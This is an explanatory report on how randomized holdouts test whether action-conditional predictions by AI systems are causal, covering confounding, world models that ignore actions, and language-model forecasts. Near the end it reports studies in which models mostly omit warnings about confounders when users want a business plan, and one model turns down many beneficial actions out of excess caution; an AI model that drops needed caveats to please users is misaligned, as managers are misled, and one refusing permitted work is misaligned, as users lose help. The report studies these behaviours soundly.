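# Randomized holdouts: testing whether an AI's predictions about actions are causal

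## What it means for a prediction about an action to be causal

A randomized holdout is a small share of real decisions that an organization makes by a chance draw with known probabilities, instead of leaving them to whoever normally makes them. It can be used to test action-conditional predictions, which are forecasts of what will happen if someone takes a named action in a described case. Many AI systems now make such predictions, such as whether a patient will relapse on a certain drug, or whether the other side in a negotiation will accept an offer that comes with a concession. People use these predictions to choose between actions, so the predictions have to capture what the action causes. A system trained on records of past decisions may have learned only what tends to accompany the action. The holdout can distinguish the action's effects from these associations because, in the randomized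 cases, nothing about the case influenced which action was chosen.

People mistook correlations for effects long before AI. *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook (Hernán and Robins, 2020), describes a population in which aspirin halves the risk of dying within five years. Doctors there prescribe it mostly to patients at high risk of cardiovascular death, so people on aspirin die one and a half times as often as people not on it. A physician who reads that ratio as the effect of aspirin and withholds the drug harms patients, even though the ratio is accurate.

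### Two probabilities

Here A is the action, Y is the outcome, and X is the information on record about the case at the time of the decision. The observational probability, P(Y|A,X), is how often Y follows A in cases with X when people choose actions as they usually do. The interventional probability, P(Y|do(A),X), is how often Y would follow if someone imposed A in cases with X, regardless of the usual reasons for choosing it. The "do" indicates that someone imposes the action instead of just observing it. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call these two activities "doing" and "seeing".

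Statisticians often put the same idea in terms of potential outcomes. Each case has one potential outcome for every available action, which is the outcome that would follow if that action were taken. A patient who might take a drug has two, written Y¹ (with the drug) and Y⁰ (without it), and the drug has an effect on this patient if they differ. Nobody observes both, since the patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so researchers mostly work with averages over many patients. The interventional probability of relapse on the drug is the share of all patients for whom Y¹ is a relapse. The observational probability is the same share among only those patients who got the drug.

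Who gets the drug depends on the decision policy, meaning the rule, person or system that normally chooses the action. The probability that the policy picks an action in a given case is that action's propensity, P(A|X). A confounder is a factor that influences both the policy's choice and the outcome, which makes the action's effect hard to separate from the confounder's.

In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) describe how a confounder could mislead an AI negotiation assistant. Negotiators may make concessions because they already think a deal is close. Deals would then tend to follow concessions in recorded conversations, and a model trained on those conversations could pick up that pattern but still fail to predict whether a concession helps when no deal is close. The confounder is the negotiator's expectation of a deal, which may not appear in the transcript.

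### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients, half of them severe cases and half mild. Doctors can see how severe a case is when they meet the patient, but they do not record it. They give a drug to 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. The drug reduces the relapse rate from 60% to 40% in severe patients and from 20% to 10% in mild ones.

| Group | Patients | Relapses | Relapse rate |
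|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, drug | 450 | 180 | 40% |
| Severe, no drug | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Mild, drug | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Mild, no drug | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| **Everyone on the drug** | 500 | 185 | 37% |
| **Everyone without it** | 500 | 120 | 24% |

The clinic's records don't include severity, so an analyst using them can compute only the last two rows. The records contain nothing else that distinguishes the patients, so X drops out of the notation. The observational probabilities are P(relapse|drug) = 37% and P(relapse|no drug) = 24%, so the drug appears to raise the risk of relapse by 13 percentage points.

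Now impose one choice on everybody. If all 1,000 patients take the drug, 40% of the severe half and 10% of the mild half relapse:

P(relapse|do(drug)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

If nobody takes it:

P(relapse|do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

The drug prevents relapse in 15 of every 100 patients. The records make it look harmful because nine-tenths of the patients on the drug are severe and nine-tenths of those without it are mild, so the comparison is mostly between severe patients on the drug (40% relapse) and mild patients without it (20%). The doctors sensibly directed the drug to the patients who needed it most, and this biased the comparison. Under their practice, 305 of the 1,000 patients relapse, but 400 would if the clinic trusted the 13-point difference and stopped prescribing the drug.

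*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case with a real model. PREDICT is a set of equations, fitted to the primary care records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, that estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes medication to lower it, the equations give a risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. Someone who read that difference as the effect of the medication would conclude that she should stop taking it. Van Geloven and colleagues think confounding is the most likely explanation. Earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, may have both led doctors to prescribe the medication and raised the patient's risk.

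### Why more records do not help

An AI model that learned from the clinic's records and predicts 37% with the drug and 24% without it is perfectly accurate on those records. It will be just as accurate on future patients as long as the same doctors keep prescribing in the same way. The usual safeguard in machine learning is to train on part of the data and check the predictions on the rest. The model will pass this check every time, because the same decision policy produced both parts of the data. *From algorithms to action* (2022), a comment on medical prediction models, argues that models can pass their validation studies and still harm patients once doctors use them to choose treatments, since the accuracy holds only under the historical treatment policy.

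No test on the same records can find the error. Suppose that at a second clinic all patients are alike, doctors prescribe the drug to half of them without regard to anything about the patient, and the drug raises relapse from 24% to 37%. The second clinic's records look exactly like the first's, but the model's predictions are causally right at the second clinic and get the direction of the drug's effect wrong at the first. Any test that takes only the records as input must give the same result for both clinics.

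This result does not depend on the numbers chosen here. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves that if people sometimes take a different action from the one in question, there is always another set of potential outcomes that would produce identical data but behave differently under intervention. A 2022 theorem by Elias Bareinboim and co-authors, summarized in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), shows that for almost all causal models, observational data are not enough to determine interventional quantities.

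Records can still show that some predictions are wrong. At the first clinic, 185 patients took the drug and relapsed, and they would still relapse if everyone took it. What the 500 patients without the drug would have done on it is unknown. So the relapse rate with everyone on the drug must lie between 18.5% and 68.5%, and by the same reasoning the rate with nobody on it lies between 12% and 62%. The records alone would disprove a model's prediction of 10% relapse under universal treatment, but they could not rule out either the true 25% or the misleading 37%, since both fall within the range. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar position on digital twins, which are simulations meant to predict how a real process will respond to interventions. It argues that observational data cannot certify that a twin is correct without assumptions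 that may be tenuous, such as that there is no confounding. It offers a statistical procedure for finding places where a twin is incorrect, and the procedure remains sound even when the data are confounded.

### When the two probabilities agree

P(Y|A,X) and P(Y|do(A),X) are equal under three conditions. Hernán and Robins treat them at length under the names exchangeability, positivity and consistency.

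**There must be no unrecorded confounder, given X.** Among cases that look the same on the record, anything else that influences the choice of action must have no bearing on the outcome. If the doctors at the first clinic had recorded severity, the analyst could have compared like with like: 40% against 60% among severe patients, and 10% against 20% among mild ones. Averaging over the two equal halves gives the correct answer, 25% against 40%, from the same patients and prescriptions. Verifying that the record is complete enough would require knowing how the patients who got the drug would have fared without it, which is the missing potential outcome. Recording more variables makes the condition more believable but, as Hernán and Robins stress, never makes it testable.

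**Overlap** means that every action under comparison has some chance of being chosen in every kind of case. For two actions, where π(X) is the propensity of one of them, this means 0 < π(X) < 1. The Oxford course notes *Chapter 9 Causal assumptions* add a stricter version, which keeps the propensity at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Estimates often need that margin because without it they can depend on a few unusual cases.

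Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate a lack of overlap with an invented clinic, where physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everybody else. With one choice of numbers in their model, the first treatment would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, and the second would cure 30%. In the records, the first cures nobody and the second cures 37.5%, because only younger patients recover under either treatment. Age is the confounder, but recording it would not fix the analysis, because no younger patient received the first treatment and so there is nobody to compare with the younger patients who received the second. Unlike the first condition, overlap can sometimes be checked in the data, by looking for kinds of case in which an action never occurs.

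The action must be well defined, which means that imposing it has to involve doing one specific thing, the same thing that was done in the records. Hernán and Robins give weight gain as an example that fails this test. Someone can gain 20 kilograms by exercising less or by eating more, and these may affect the heart differently, so "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms" has no single value. "Give the drug" has the same problem if the dose varies and affects the outcome. Some vagueness always remains, and experts have to judge whether it could change the outcome.

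Choosing the action at random satisfies the first two conditions by design. Hernán and Robins compare potential outcomes to a patient's genes, because both are fixed before the draw. The draw therefore cannot depend on them, and confounders that nobody recorded or thought of are balanced across the actions, apart from chance differences. Every action in the draw has a known probability above zero, so overlap holds for every case that enters the draw. The third condition still depends on someone defining what each action consists of.

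### Letting chance settle a few decisions

The proposal is to leave most decisions to the decision policy, randomize a small, known share of them, and check the model's predictions on that share. Muralidharan, Cardin and colleagues recommended this in *Causality in machine learning*, based on their work on prediction systems at Google. They called it the best and most obvious way to find out how well a system predicts the effects of actions it would not normally take. At the first clinic, a coin toss might decide whether to give the drug for one patient in twenty. About half the patients in each randomized group, with and without the drug, are then severe cases. Relapse runs close to 25% with the drug and 40% without it. A model that predicted 37% with the drug and 24% without it is visibly wrong here, though its predictions still match the outcomes in the ordinary cases. The test works even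 if nobody records severity or suspects that it matters. How to run and score it, how many cases it needs, and the downsides of randomizing them are separate problems.

Such checks seem to be uncommon, at least for AI models that predict how people will respond. Jiang and Wang audited 113 works published between 1999 and 2026 and could classify the main evaluation in 106 of them. In 32, the evaluation compared predictions with what followed actions in recorded data, which tests the observational probability. Only 9 measured a real person's response to an action that the system or the experimenter had assigned, and only 2 of those also scored an explicit forecast against the response. None of the 25 works on language models contained such an experiment. Jiang and Wang caution that these counts describe their sample and not the whole field. The two studies that met both conditions assigned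 the action at random. One randomly chose the next step in a tutoring program. The other randomly assigned people to a successful or failed robot demonstration, then compared predictions of how far they would trust the robot on other tasks with the trust they reported.

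## How models trained on past decisions learn the wrong thing

In the drug example, the model went wrong because its data didn't include how ill each patient was, which the doctors knew. Models trained on past decisions can also go wrong in other ways, some of which occur even when the data includes everything that matters. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

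### Treatment the model could not see

The standard example is a 1997 model that predicts which hospital patients with pneumonia will die. In 2015, researchers applied a newer method to the same problem that shows how each feature of a patient changes the prediction. They found that asthma lowered the predicted risk, the reverse of what doctors would expect. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) traces the pattern to a hospital protocol that gave patients with asthma additional treatment. According to *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023), these patients were more likely to go straight to intensive care. The records were accurate, since patients with asthma did survive more often. But the model's data included asthma and not the extra care, so the benefit of the care looked like a benefit of having asthma.

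The low figure is correct for a hospital that wants to know how a patient will do under its usual care. Using it to decide whom to send home is dangerous, because those patients would lose the treatment that produced the low figure. All the patients in the data were in hospital, so the records don't show what happens to patients who are sent home instead. Using the model this way assumes that a patient at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* points out that the 1997 work stated this assumption explicitly, and that later readers seem to have missed it.

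The 2015 researchers responded by changing the weight on asthma by hand, and *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates the same kind of edit. Such an edit can remove a figure that doctors recognize as absurd, but it can't supply the risk of sending a patient with asthma home, because nobody observed that risk. Editing by hand will also miss errors that look reasonable. The model in the 2022 paper also raises the predicted likelihood of death by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, and predicts lower risk for people over 100. These patterns may partly reflect how doctors treat people of different ages. The paper concludes that finding the true effect of age would take further causal experiments and analysis.

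Adding the missing treatment to the model's inputs may not be enough either. Intensive care comes after the asthma diagnosis and partly because of it, so a model that includes it as an input estimates something different, which is how patients with asthma fare compared with others who get the same care. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* warns that model designers need to handle such variables separately.

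### Models that make no use of the action

A world model predicts how a scene will change if a robot or other agent takes a given action. Developers often train these models on recordings of skilled operators doing a task well. Even if the recordings show the whole scene, such a model can fail to learn what the actions do.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, set out the reason formally. Let s be the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. T(s′|s,a) is the true effect of the action, and π(a|s) is how often the operator chooses it in that state. Averaged over the operator's choices, the next state follows

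T^π(s′|s) = Σₐ T(s′|s,a) π(a|s)

The action does not appear on the left-hand side, so T^π describes what usually happens next in state s, whatever the command. Suppose the operator moves left in 99 of every 100 visits to s. T^π is then almost the same as what happens after moving left, and a model that has learned only T^π will mispredict one recorded visit in 100. Training therefore does little to teach it what moving right would do. If the operator always moves left, the recordings contain nothing from which the model could learn this.

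This failure of overlap is easy to overlook because every position and every movement may be common in the recordings, even though certain pairs of position and movement never occur. A model's accuracy on the recordings doesn't predict how it will do on the missing pairs.

To test this, Nam and colleagues trained models on four standard tasks and evaluated them on eight variants with different goals. In one of these tasks, Push-T, the agent has to push a block into a target position, so an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. In the variant Avoid-T, the agent has to keep clear of the block. The physics is the same. The positions and movements are individually familiar, which the researchers checked statistically, but their combinations are rare in the training data. Five of the models worked from images. Three others received the true positions directly, so any errors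 they made would be about dynamics, not about reading the image.

When the models were given the true positions, planning success held up or improved in the variants that involve only moving through free space, including Avoid-T. It fell consistently in the variants where the agent has to handle objects, and prediction error there often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. The models working from images did worse still. Nam and colleagues suggest that free movement is easier because its effects can be learned in one place and reused in another. When an agent touches an object, the effect of a movement depends on the exact arrangement, so the model needs examples of that arrangement.

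They also looked for the shortcut directly by replacing the recorded action with others, while holding the state fixed, and measuring how much the model's internal prediction changed. It changed less in states where the goal had largely determined what the expert did, as expected from the formal argument. A small change does not prove that a prediction is wrong, since the action may have little effect in some states.

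### What robot world models do with an unusual command

Unlike doctors, robotics researchers can use a simulator to replay the same starting state under different actions and see the outcome of each. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues, recommends such tests, along with controls in which the tester shuffles, hides or falsifies the action to see whether the prediction changes. The survey traces the problem to the demonstrations, in which a skilled operator chooses actions that already suit the scene, so a model can predict the usual outcome without using the action.

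The simplest test is to command the robot to do nothing. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with a world model called DreamDojo in *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, and the predicted robot kept moving. They think part of the problem is how DreamDojo learns from videos of people, which have no record of commands. A separate model infers a code for the action from each pair of successive frames, but the code also picks up the background and camera movement. Retraining that focused on the moving body and the objects it handles reduced the error in following robot commands by 35% in the smaller version of DreamDojo and 30% in the larger.

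*WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared six world models with three simulators on more than 18,000 test cases. In one set of tests, it ran commands recorded for one task in the scene of another and checked whether the predicted robot arm moved as the simulated one did. All six models became less accurate as the borrowed motion departed further from what was usual in the scene. In a block-stacking case study, it added a growing error to the commands. The simulated task failed permanently once the error reached 0.05. One model did not predict permanent failure until the error reached 0.374, and another did not until it reached 1.78.

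A model that predicts success too readily is a poor guide to which action to take. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) measured this by giving 12 model configurations commands that should fail, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early, and scoring how often they predicted the failure. Further training on one robot's demonstrations, most of them successful, raised the smaller DreamDojo model's completion rate on normally commanded tasks from 14% to 92%, but its score for predicting failures fell from 48.7 to 23.1 out of 100. The larger model's completion rate rose from 18% to 92% while its failure score stayed at 12.8, so a test of normal commands alone would have shown a large improvement in both models.

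These scores depend partly on who judges the videos. MiraBench uses AI judges that agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time. When Co and colleagues tried an AI judge on videos made from unfamiliar commands, it classified 91.7% of them as following the command, while people classified only 42.2% that way. Their main measure, which directly compares the arm's motion with the simulator's, tracked human ratings much better.

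Newer models are improving. *PrimeSim* (November 2026) reports that, on one of the three WorldSimProbe simulators, its model scored 72.3 out of 100 for reproducing the movements of varied human operators and partly trained controllers, compared with 50.4 for the earlier model Ctrl-World. Predicting what happens to objects after contact, which was the hardest part for the models in *AnyGoal*, is still difficult. The new model scored 37.1 on this, and Ctrl-World scored 25.0.

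### When a model's own actions count as evidence

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the items before it, as a language model does with words. It can go wrong in another way when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

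In these recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. The model learns both facts correctly. When the model plays in the expert's place, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize, although the real chance is one half.

The mistake is in what the action implies about the hidden location, θ. Treating the action as an ordinary observation gives

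P(prize|a) = Σ_θ P(prize|θ,a) P(θ|a) = 1

and treating it as an intervention gives

P(prize|do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize|θ,a) P(θ) = 1/2

The two lines differ only in the last factor. When the expert opens box 1, that is evidence that the prize is there, so P(θ|a) is the right term. But when the model opens box 1, its choice had nothing to do with the prize, so its estimate of θ should not change. If the model updates its estimate anyway, it makes an error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. More recordings of the expert would not fix this, because the model already describes the expert perfectly.

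The error can build up over repeated choices. In a second example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model trained on this expert tries machine 3 and gets nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, its estimate that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, because the choice raises the estimate more than the loss lowers it. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the estimate falls to about 8%. Ortega and colleagues ran three twenty-round games with each method. The model settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of the three games when it counted its choices as evidence, but was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three when it treated them as interventions. Three games are too few to be much of a test, but the calculation for machine 3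 doesn't depend on them.

The remedy is for the model to learn from the effects of its own actions but not from the fact that it chose them. To train a model this way, Ortega and colleagues let it make its own move, then have an expert who knows θ reveal the move they would have made. The less probability the model gave to the expert's move, the larger its penalty. The expert has to be available during training because recordings alone are not enough. If the model opens box 2 but the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A different recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because in that one the prize was in box 2. In 2021 the researchers called learning from recordings alone an open problem.

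The words a language model wrote earlier in a conversation are its actions, and the user's words are observations. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its guess as a fact, even after the customer corrects it. They expect this error to be small where the context reveals most of what the expert the model imitates knew, and large where it is ambiguous.

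This matters even when the model isn't the one acting. If asked what would happen when a novice opens box 1, it will also predict a prize, because everyone who opened a box in the recordings knew more than a novice.

### Imitating and comparing

Some recent robot controllers first predict how the scene will develop and then infer which action would go with that future. This looks like reasoning about consequences. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that it need not be. Write h for the history the controller sees and y for the future. If training succeeds perfectly and the controller samples from what it has learned, it chooses action a with probability

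Σ_y p(y|h) p(a|h,y) = p(a|h)

which is how often the demonstrator chose it. In this idealized setting, a controller that imagines the future ends up with the same behavior as one that copies the demonstrator directly. The extra step may still make learning easier in practice, as Yu acknowledges.

Choosing well requires using the model differently, by fixing each candidate action in turn, predicting what follows, and comparing the predictions. The same learned probabilities can sometimes be used for this, because dividing p(y|h) p(a|h,y) by p(a|h) gives p(y|h,a), the probability of outcome y given history h and action a. Yu's conditions for interpreting that as P(y|h,do(a)), the probability of y if we intervene to take action a, are the same three that Hernán and Robins discuss: the action is well defined, there is no hidden confounder given the history, and every action has some chance of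 being taken in each history. If any of these conditions fails, using a larger model does not fix the problem.

Yu also calculates how much one intervention can help. Suppose the demonstrator always takes action 0, which gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in one possible world and 0 in another, and the recordings of the demonstrator are identical in both. A learner that takes action 1 with probability p falls short of the best choice by (1 − p)/2 in the first world and by p/2 in the second. No value of p guarantees a loss smaller than 1/4, and copying the demonstrator risks a loss of 1/2. Trying action 1 once shows which world the learner is in, and the loss falls to zero. One try is enough only because the reward for action 1 is not random within each world.

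### When ordinary training is enough

Ordinary training does give causal predictions when these conditions hold, and some systems come close to meeting them by design.

Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, work out the case of a robot whose controlling program chooses each action from the recorded history alone. Say the robot pushes blocks whose mass nobody recorded. The mass affects how far a block slides, but the program did not know it either. Among cases with the same history, heavy blocks are therefore as common under hard pushes as under gentle ones:

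P(mass|H,A) = P(mass|H)

The missing information makes the predictions less certain but doesn't bias them. Hidden information causes confounding only if it also affects the choice of action, as it would if a human operator felt the weight of the block and pushed harder because of it. Remedies include recording what the operator knew and varying some actions at random. Random variation also helps with overlap, because it produces data on different actions in the same situation, which a program that always responds the same way cannot provide.

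The deployed systems closest to this are ones in which software makes the decision and its operator logs everything the software used. Programs that select advertisements or recommendations can work this way, particularly if the operator adds some random variation. Chatbots are another case. A chatbot draws each word at random, with probabilities computed from the conversation so far, so a complete log contains everything that influenced the reply. Hidden confounders are not a problem for a model trained on such logs to predict how users react, as long as the logs include any instructions the user did not see. But the model will have few examples of replies that the chatbot seldom gives.

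Systems that learn by trial and error from their own actions have a similar advantage. Examples in the survey by Wang and colleagues include the game-playing program MuZero and the robots of the DayDreamer project. Such systems choose actions based on observations they have on record, and usually try some actions at random. Ortega and colleagues add that researchers in this field have always correctly treated an action as something set from outside.

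Recordings of people are a weaker basis for learning the effects of actions, because people can act on information that wasn't recorded. Someone operating a robot by remote control may notice things that its cameras miss, and a doctor or negotiator almost always knows more than the file contains.

Even a model that meets the conditions can predict badly when a planner uses it to choose actions. The planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, which may lead it to actions with few examples in the data, where the model is most likely to be wrong. Yu therefore distinguishes causally correct predictions about the recorded actions from accurate predictions about the actions a planner would pick. For example, a model trained on a chatbot's logs might accurately predict the effects of the chatbot's usual replies but not those of an unusual reply that a planner would prefer.

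## Language models asked what a decision would lead to

A language model can reason correctly about causes and still mislead a decision-maker if it is asked for the wrong probability. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a 2026 post by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives an example. It considers a hypothetical senior policymaker who must decide whether to back a US pause on training the most advanced AI models. FutureSearch asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 how likely it was that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion in damage if a pause became law before the end of 2026, and how likely it was if no pause did. The model answered about 62% with a pause and 8% without.

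The model's written reasoning attributes the higher chance of a disaster to a sudden shock, not to the pause itself, though most people would take these numbers to mean that a pause makes a disaster almost eight times as likely. The reasoning gave a pause only a 1.5% chance of passing because the president and Congress both opposed one, and it described a sudden shock as the only thing that could change their minds within weeks. A future with a pause was therefore "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock", and the shock is a confounder because it would also make large damages likely.

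These forecasts are compatible with a pause that prevents disasters. Here is one set of invented numbers that fits them:

| | Chance of this situation | Chance that a pause passes | Disaster risk with a pause | Disaster risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 3% | 40% | 76% | 90% |
| No shock | 97% | 0.3% | 5% | 6.5% |

A pause lowers the risk in both situations. It passes 1.5% of the time overall, and about 80% of the pauses that pass follow a shock. Only about 2% of the futures without a pause contain a shock. So the observational probabilities are

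P(disaster|pause) ≈ 0.80 × 76% + 0.20 × 5% ≈ 62%

P(disaster|no pause) ≈ 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 6.5% ≈ 8%

while the interventional ones are

P(disaster|do(pause)) = 0.03 × 76% + 0.97 × 5% ≈ 7%

P(disaster|do(no pause)) = 0.03 × 90% + 0.97 × 6.5% ≈ 9%

The forecasts of 62% and 8% would also fit other invented numbers in which a pause does nothing or makes things worse, so the forecasts provide almost no evidence about the effect of a pause.

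An answer of 62% is reasonable for the question asked. Someone who had been out of contact for months and learned only that a pause had passed should suspect that something terrible had happened. But a legislator already knows whether a shock has occurred, and backing the pause does not cause one. Scott Alexander gives a similar example on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in which an AI gives the Democrats better odds with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as their presidential candidate than with Gavin Newsom, only because her nomination would be a sign of an economic crisis that voters blame on the Republicans.

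### Asking for the causal answer

Alexander's solution is to ask the AI to answer the causal question, even though nobody can reliably grade the answer afterwards. He reports that FutureSearch added causal forecasts to its product after he sent the company a draft of his post. FutureSearch calls its version "decision forecasts" and limits them to cases that meet four conditions:

- One specific person is deciding. With a committee, the forecaster starts to reason about what would lead its members to agree.
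- The decider supplies the context, such as a grant application.
- The decision is soon, so the forecaster need not predict what will happen in the meantime.
- The decision is hard to undo. Otherwise "no" may only mean "not this month".

The company then adds a paragraph of instructions to the question. The model should imagine that it is in the room with the decision-maker, who will decide soon, and that it will influence them. It should treat each option as a separate hypothetical and count everything that follows from the choice, including other people's reactions.

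FutureSearch says it arrived at this through practice rather than theory, but the conditions resemble those that make the two probabilities agree. If the choice depends on advice given in the room, it is weaker evidence about events outside. A decider who shares everything they know avoids the problem in the drug example, where the doctors left severity off the record. A short wait leaves less time for a new event to affect both the choice and the outcome. The fourth condition helps make the action well defined, as do the instructions about other people's reactions. A public donation may attract other funders and an anonymous one may not, so "the effect of donating $1,000" depends on which is meant. Users can change the default instructions to specify this.

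The pause fails the first condition because no one person can enact it. The post acknowledges that the method does not fix this example. One-off national decisions are also hard to test by experiment. Grantmaking is a better fit because a funder usually has the application in hand, has to decide in the current round, and can't easily get the money back.

The post, a company's description of its own product, says that decision forecasts appear to work as well as a great human adviser. It bases this on the model's reasoning looking right and reports no test against the outcomes of randomized decisions. Reading the reasoning is a good way to catch an argument like the one about the shock, but it can't show whether the predicted effect is the right size. If the projects the model has read about mostly won grants because they were already promising, the model could follow the instructions perfectly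 and still overestimate what a grant achieves.

### Predicting the results of trials

The instruction to answer causally helps only if the model has learned something about the effects of actions. Language models have an advantage over a model trained on one clinic's records because their training text includes reports of experiments, such as randomized trials, which describe what happened when researchers imposed an action. To test whether language models can extend what they learned to actions that nobody has tried, researchers have asked them to predict the results of experiments.

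Early results were promising. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 published field experiments, with weaker results on topics such as ethnicity and social norms.

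A larger study by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to a summary by the economics researcher Steve Bickley, it covered 70 experiments in the United States with almost 120,000 participants. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real results and often ranked treatments well, but the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The predictions are therefore good enough for choosing between two messages that cost the same, but overestimating effects this much is a serious error when deciding whether either message is worth paying for.

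A model may predict the results of published experiments well because it has read them. To address this, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. Nearly all of the studies were randomized trials. Researchers often register a plan before they run a trial. Vivalt gave the models these plans and asked them to predict the size of each effect without internet access. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. To compare effects on different outcomes, Vivalt expressed them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies between people.

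The newest model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported effect. Many of the effects were small, so comparing its error with that of simple guesses is more informative than the error alone. Guessing the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 SD. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that guess and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Some of Astra's error comes from noise in the trials. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's squared error was less than half that of guessing the average effect.

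The forecasts were also fairly well calibrated. A line fitted to Astra's forecasts and the reported effects had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal. This suggests much less exaggeration than GPT-4 showed in the *Nature* study. Vivalt asked the models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time.

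Vivalt cannot completely rule out that some results leaked into the training data. But the models still beat the average guess after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those they had predicted best, where leaks were most likely. The selection of questions is a bigger limitation. The plans had to be detailed, and most of the 14,103 questions originally drawn from them had no clear match in the published results. Studies with vague plans or unusual outcomes may be harder to predict.

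This is good evidence that language models know a lot about effects, but it does not show that they use this knowledge whenever someone asks for advice. The plan of a randomized trial describes the participants and specifies that chance will decide who gets the treatment, so the model has no reason to take the assignment as a sign of something else. The policymaker's question about a pause included no such information. Trials also mostly report averages over many people, while a decision-maker often wants to know about one case.

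### Giving advice when the evidence is weak

Managers often bring a correlation to a language model and ask what to do about it. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four models on six such correlations. In one, companies that had adopted AI had labor costs 15% lower on average, a difference that their size or industry could also explain. Half of the prompts asked the model to examine causal relationships in the data academically. The other half asked for advice on a management decision, in a form suitable for a management meeting. Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder.

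Between 92% and 100% of each model's responses to the academic prompts were cautious, compared with between 7% and 18% for the management prompts. Almost all the cautious responses to the management prompts came from one scenario, in which the manager asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five, where the manager wanted a recommendation or help in justifying one, 1 of 200 responses was cautious. Okumura then asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the share of cautious responses rose to between 73% and 100%.

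The models could evidently recognize the problem, but they usually didn't mention it when the user wanted a plan. The exact rates are less certain because Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the responses, including its own, and the only human check was by Okumura, who graded 50 responses from one model. Asking for something to present at a meeting also discourages caveats. The study measured whether the models mentioned alternative explanations, not whether their advice was bad. Still, managers who do not know to ask about confounding most need the warning, and the models seldom gave it to them.

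*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) required models to decide whether to go ahead with an action. The test simulates routine software operations, such as adding an index to a database, and some cases include a hidden confounder strong enough to reverse the apparent effect, as in the drug example. Two Claude models received a summary of the records, a diagram of the causal relationships, and instructions to approve an action only if the evidence showed it was safe.

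In the cases with the strong confounder, models given a short prompt that allowed only a one-word verdict approved a harmful action 10.2% of the time. When the models could reason first and had worked examples, this fell to 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus achieved this partly by being cautious. It correctly approved the action in 20% of cases, although the action was beneficial in 54.5%. Rovai's program, CIVeX, approved no harmful actions and correctly approved the action in 39.4% of cases. CIVeX uses a fixed rule to check whether the effect can be identified from the records, and if it can't, the program may request an experiment. Without experiments, CIVeX approved nothing in these cases, so all of its advantage over refusing every action came from them. The experiments were simulated and gave clean randomized data, which real ones may not, and the program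 depends on the diagram being correct.

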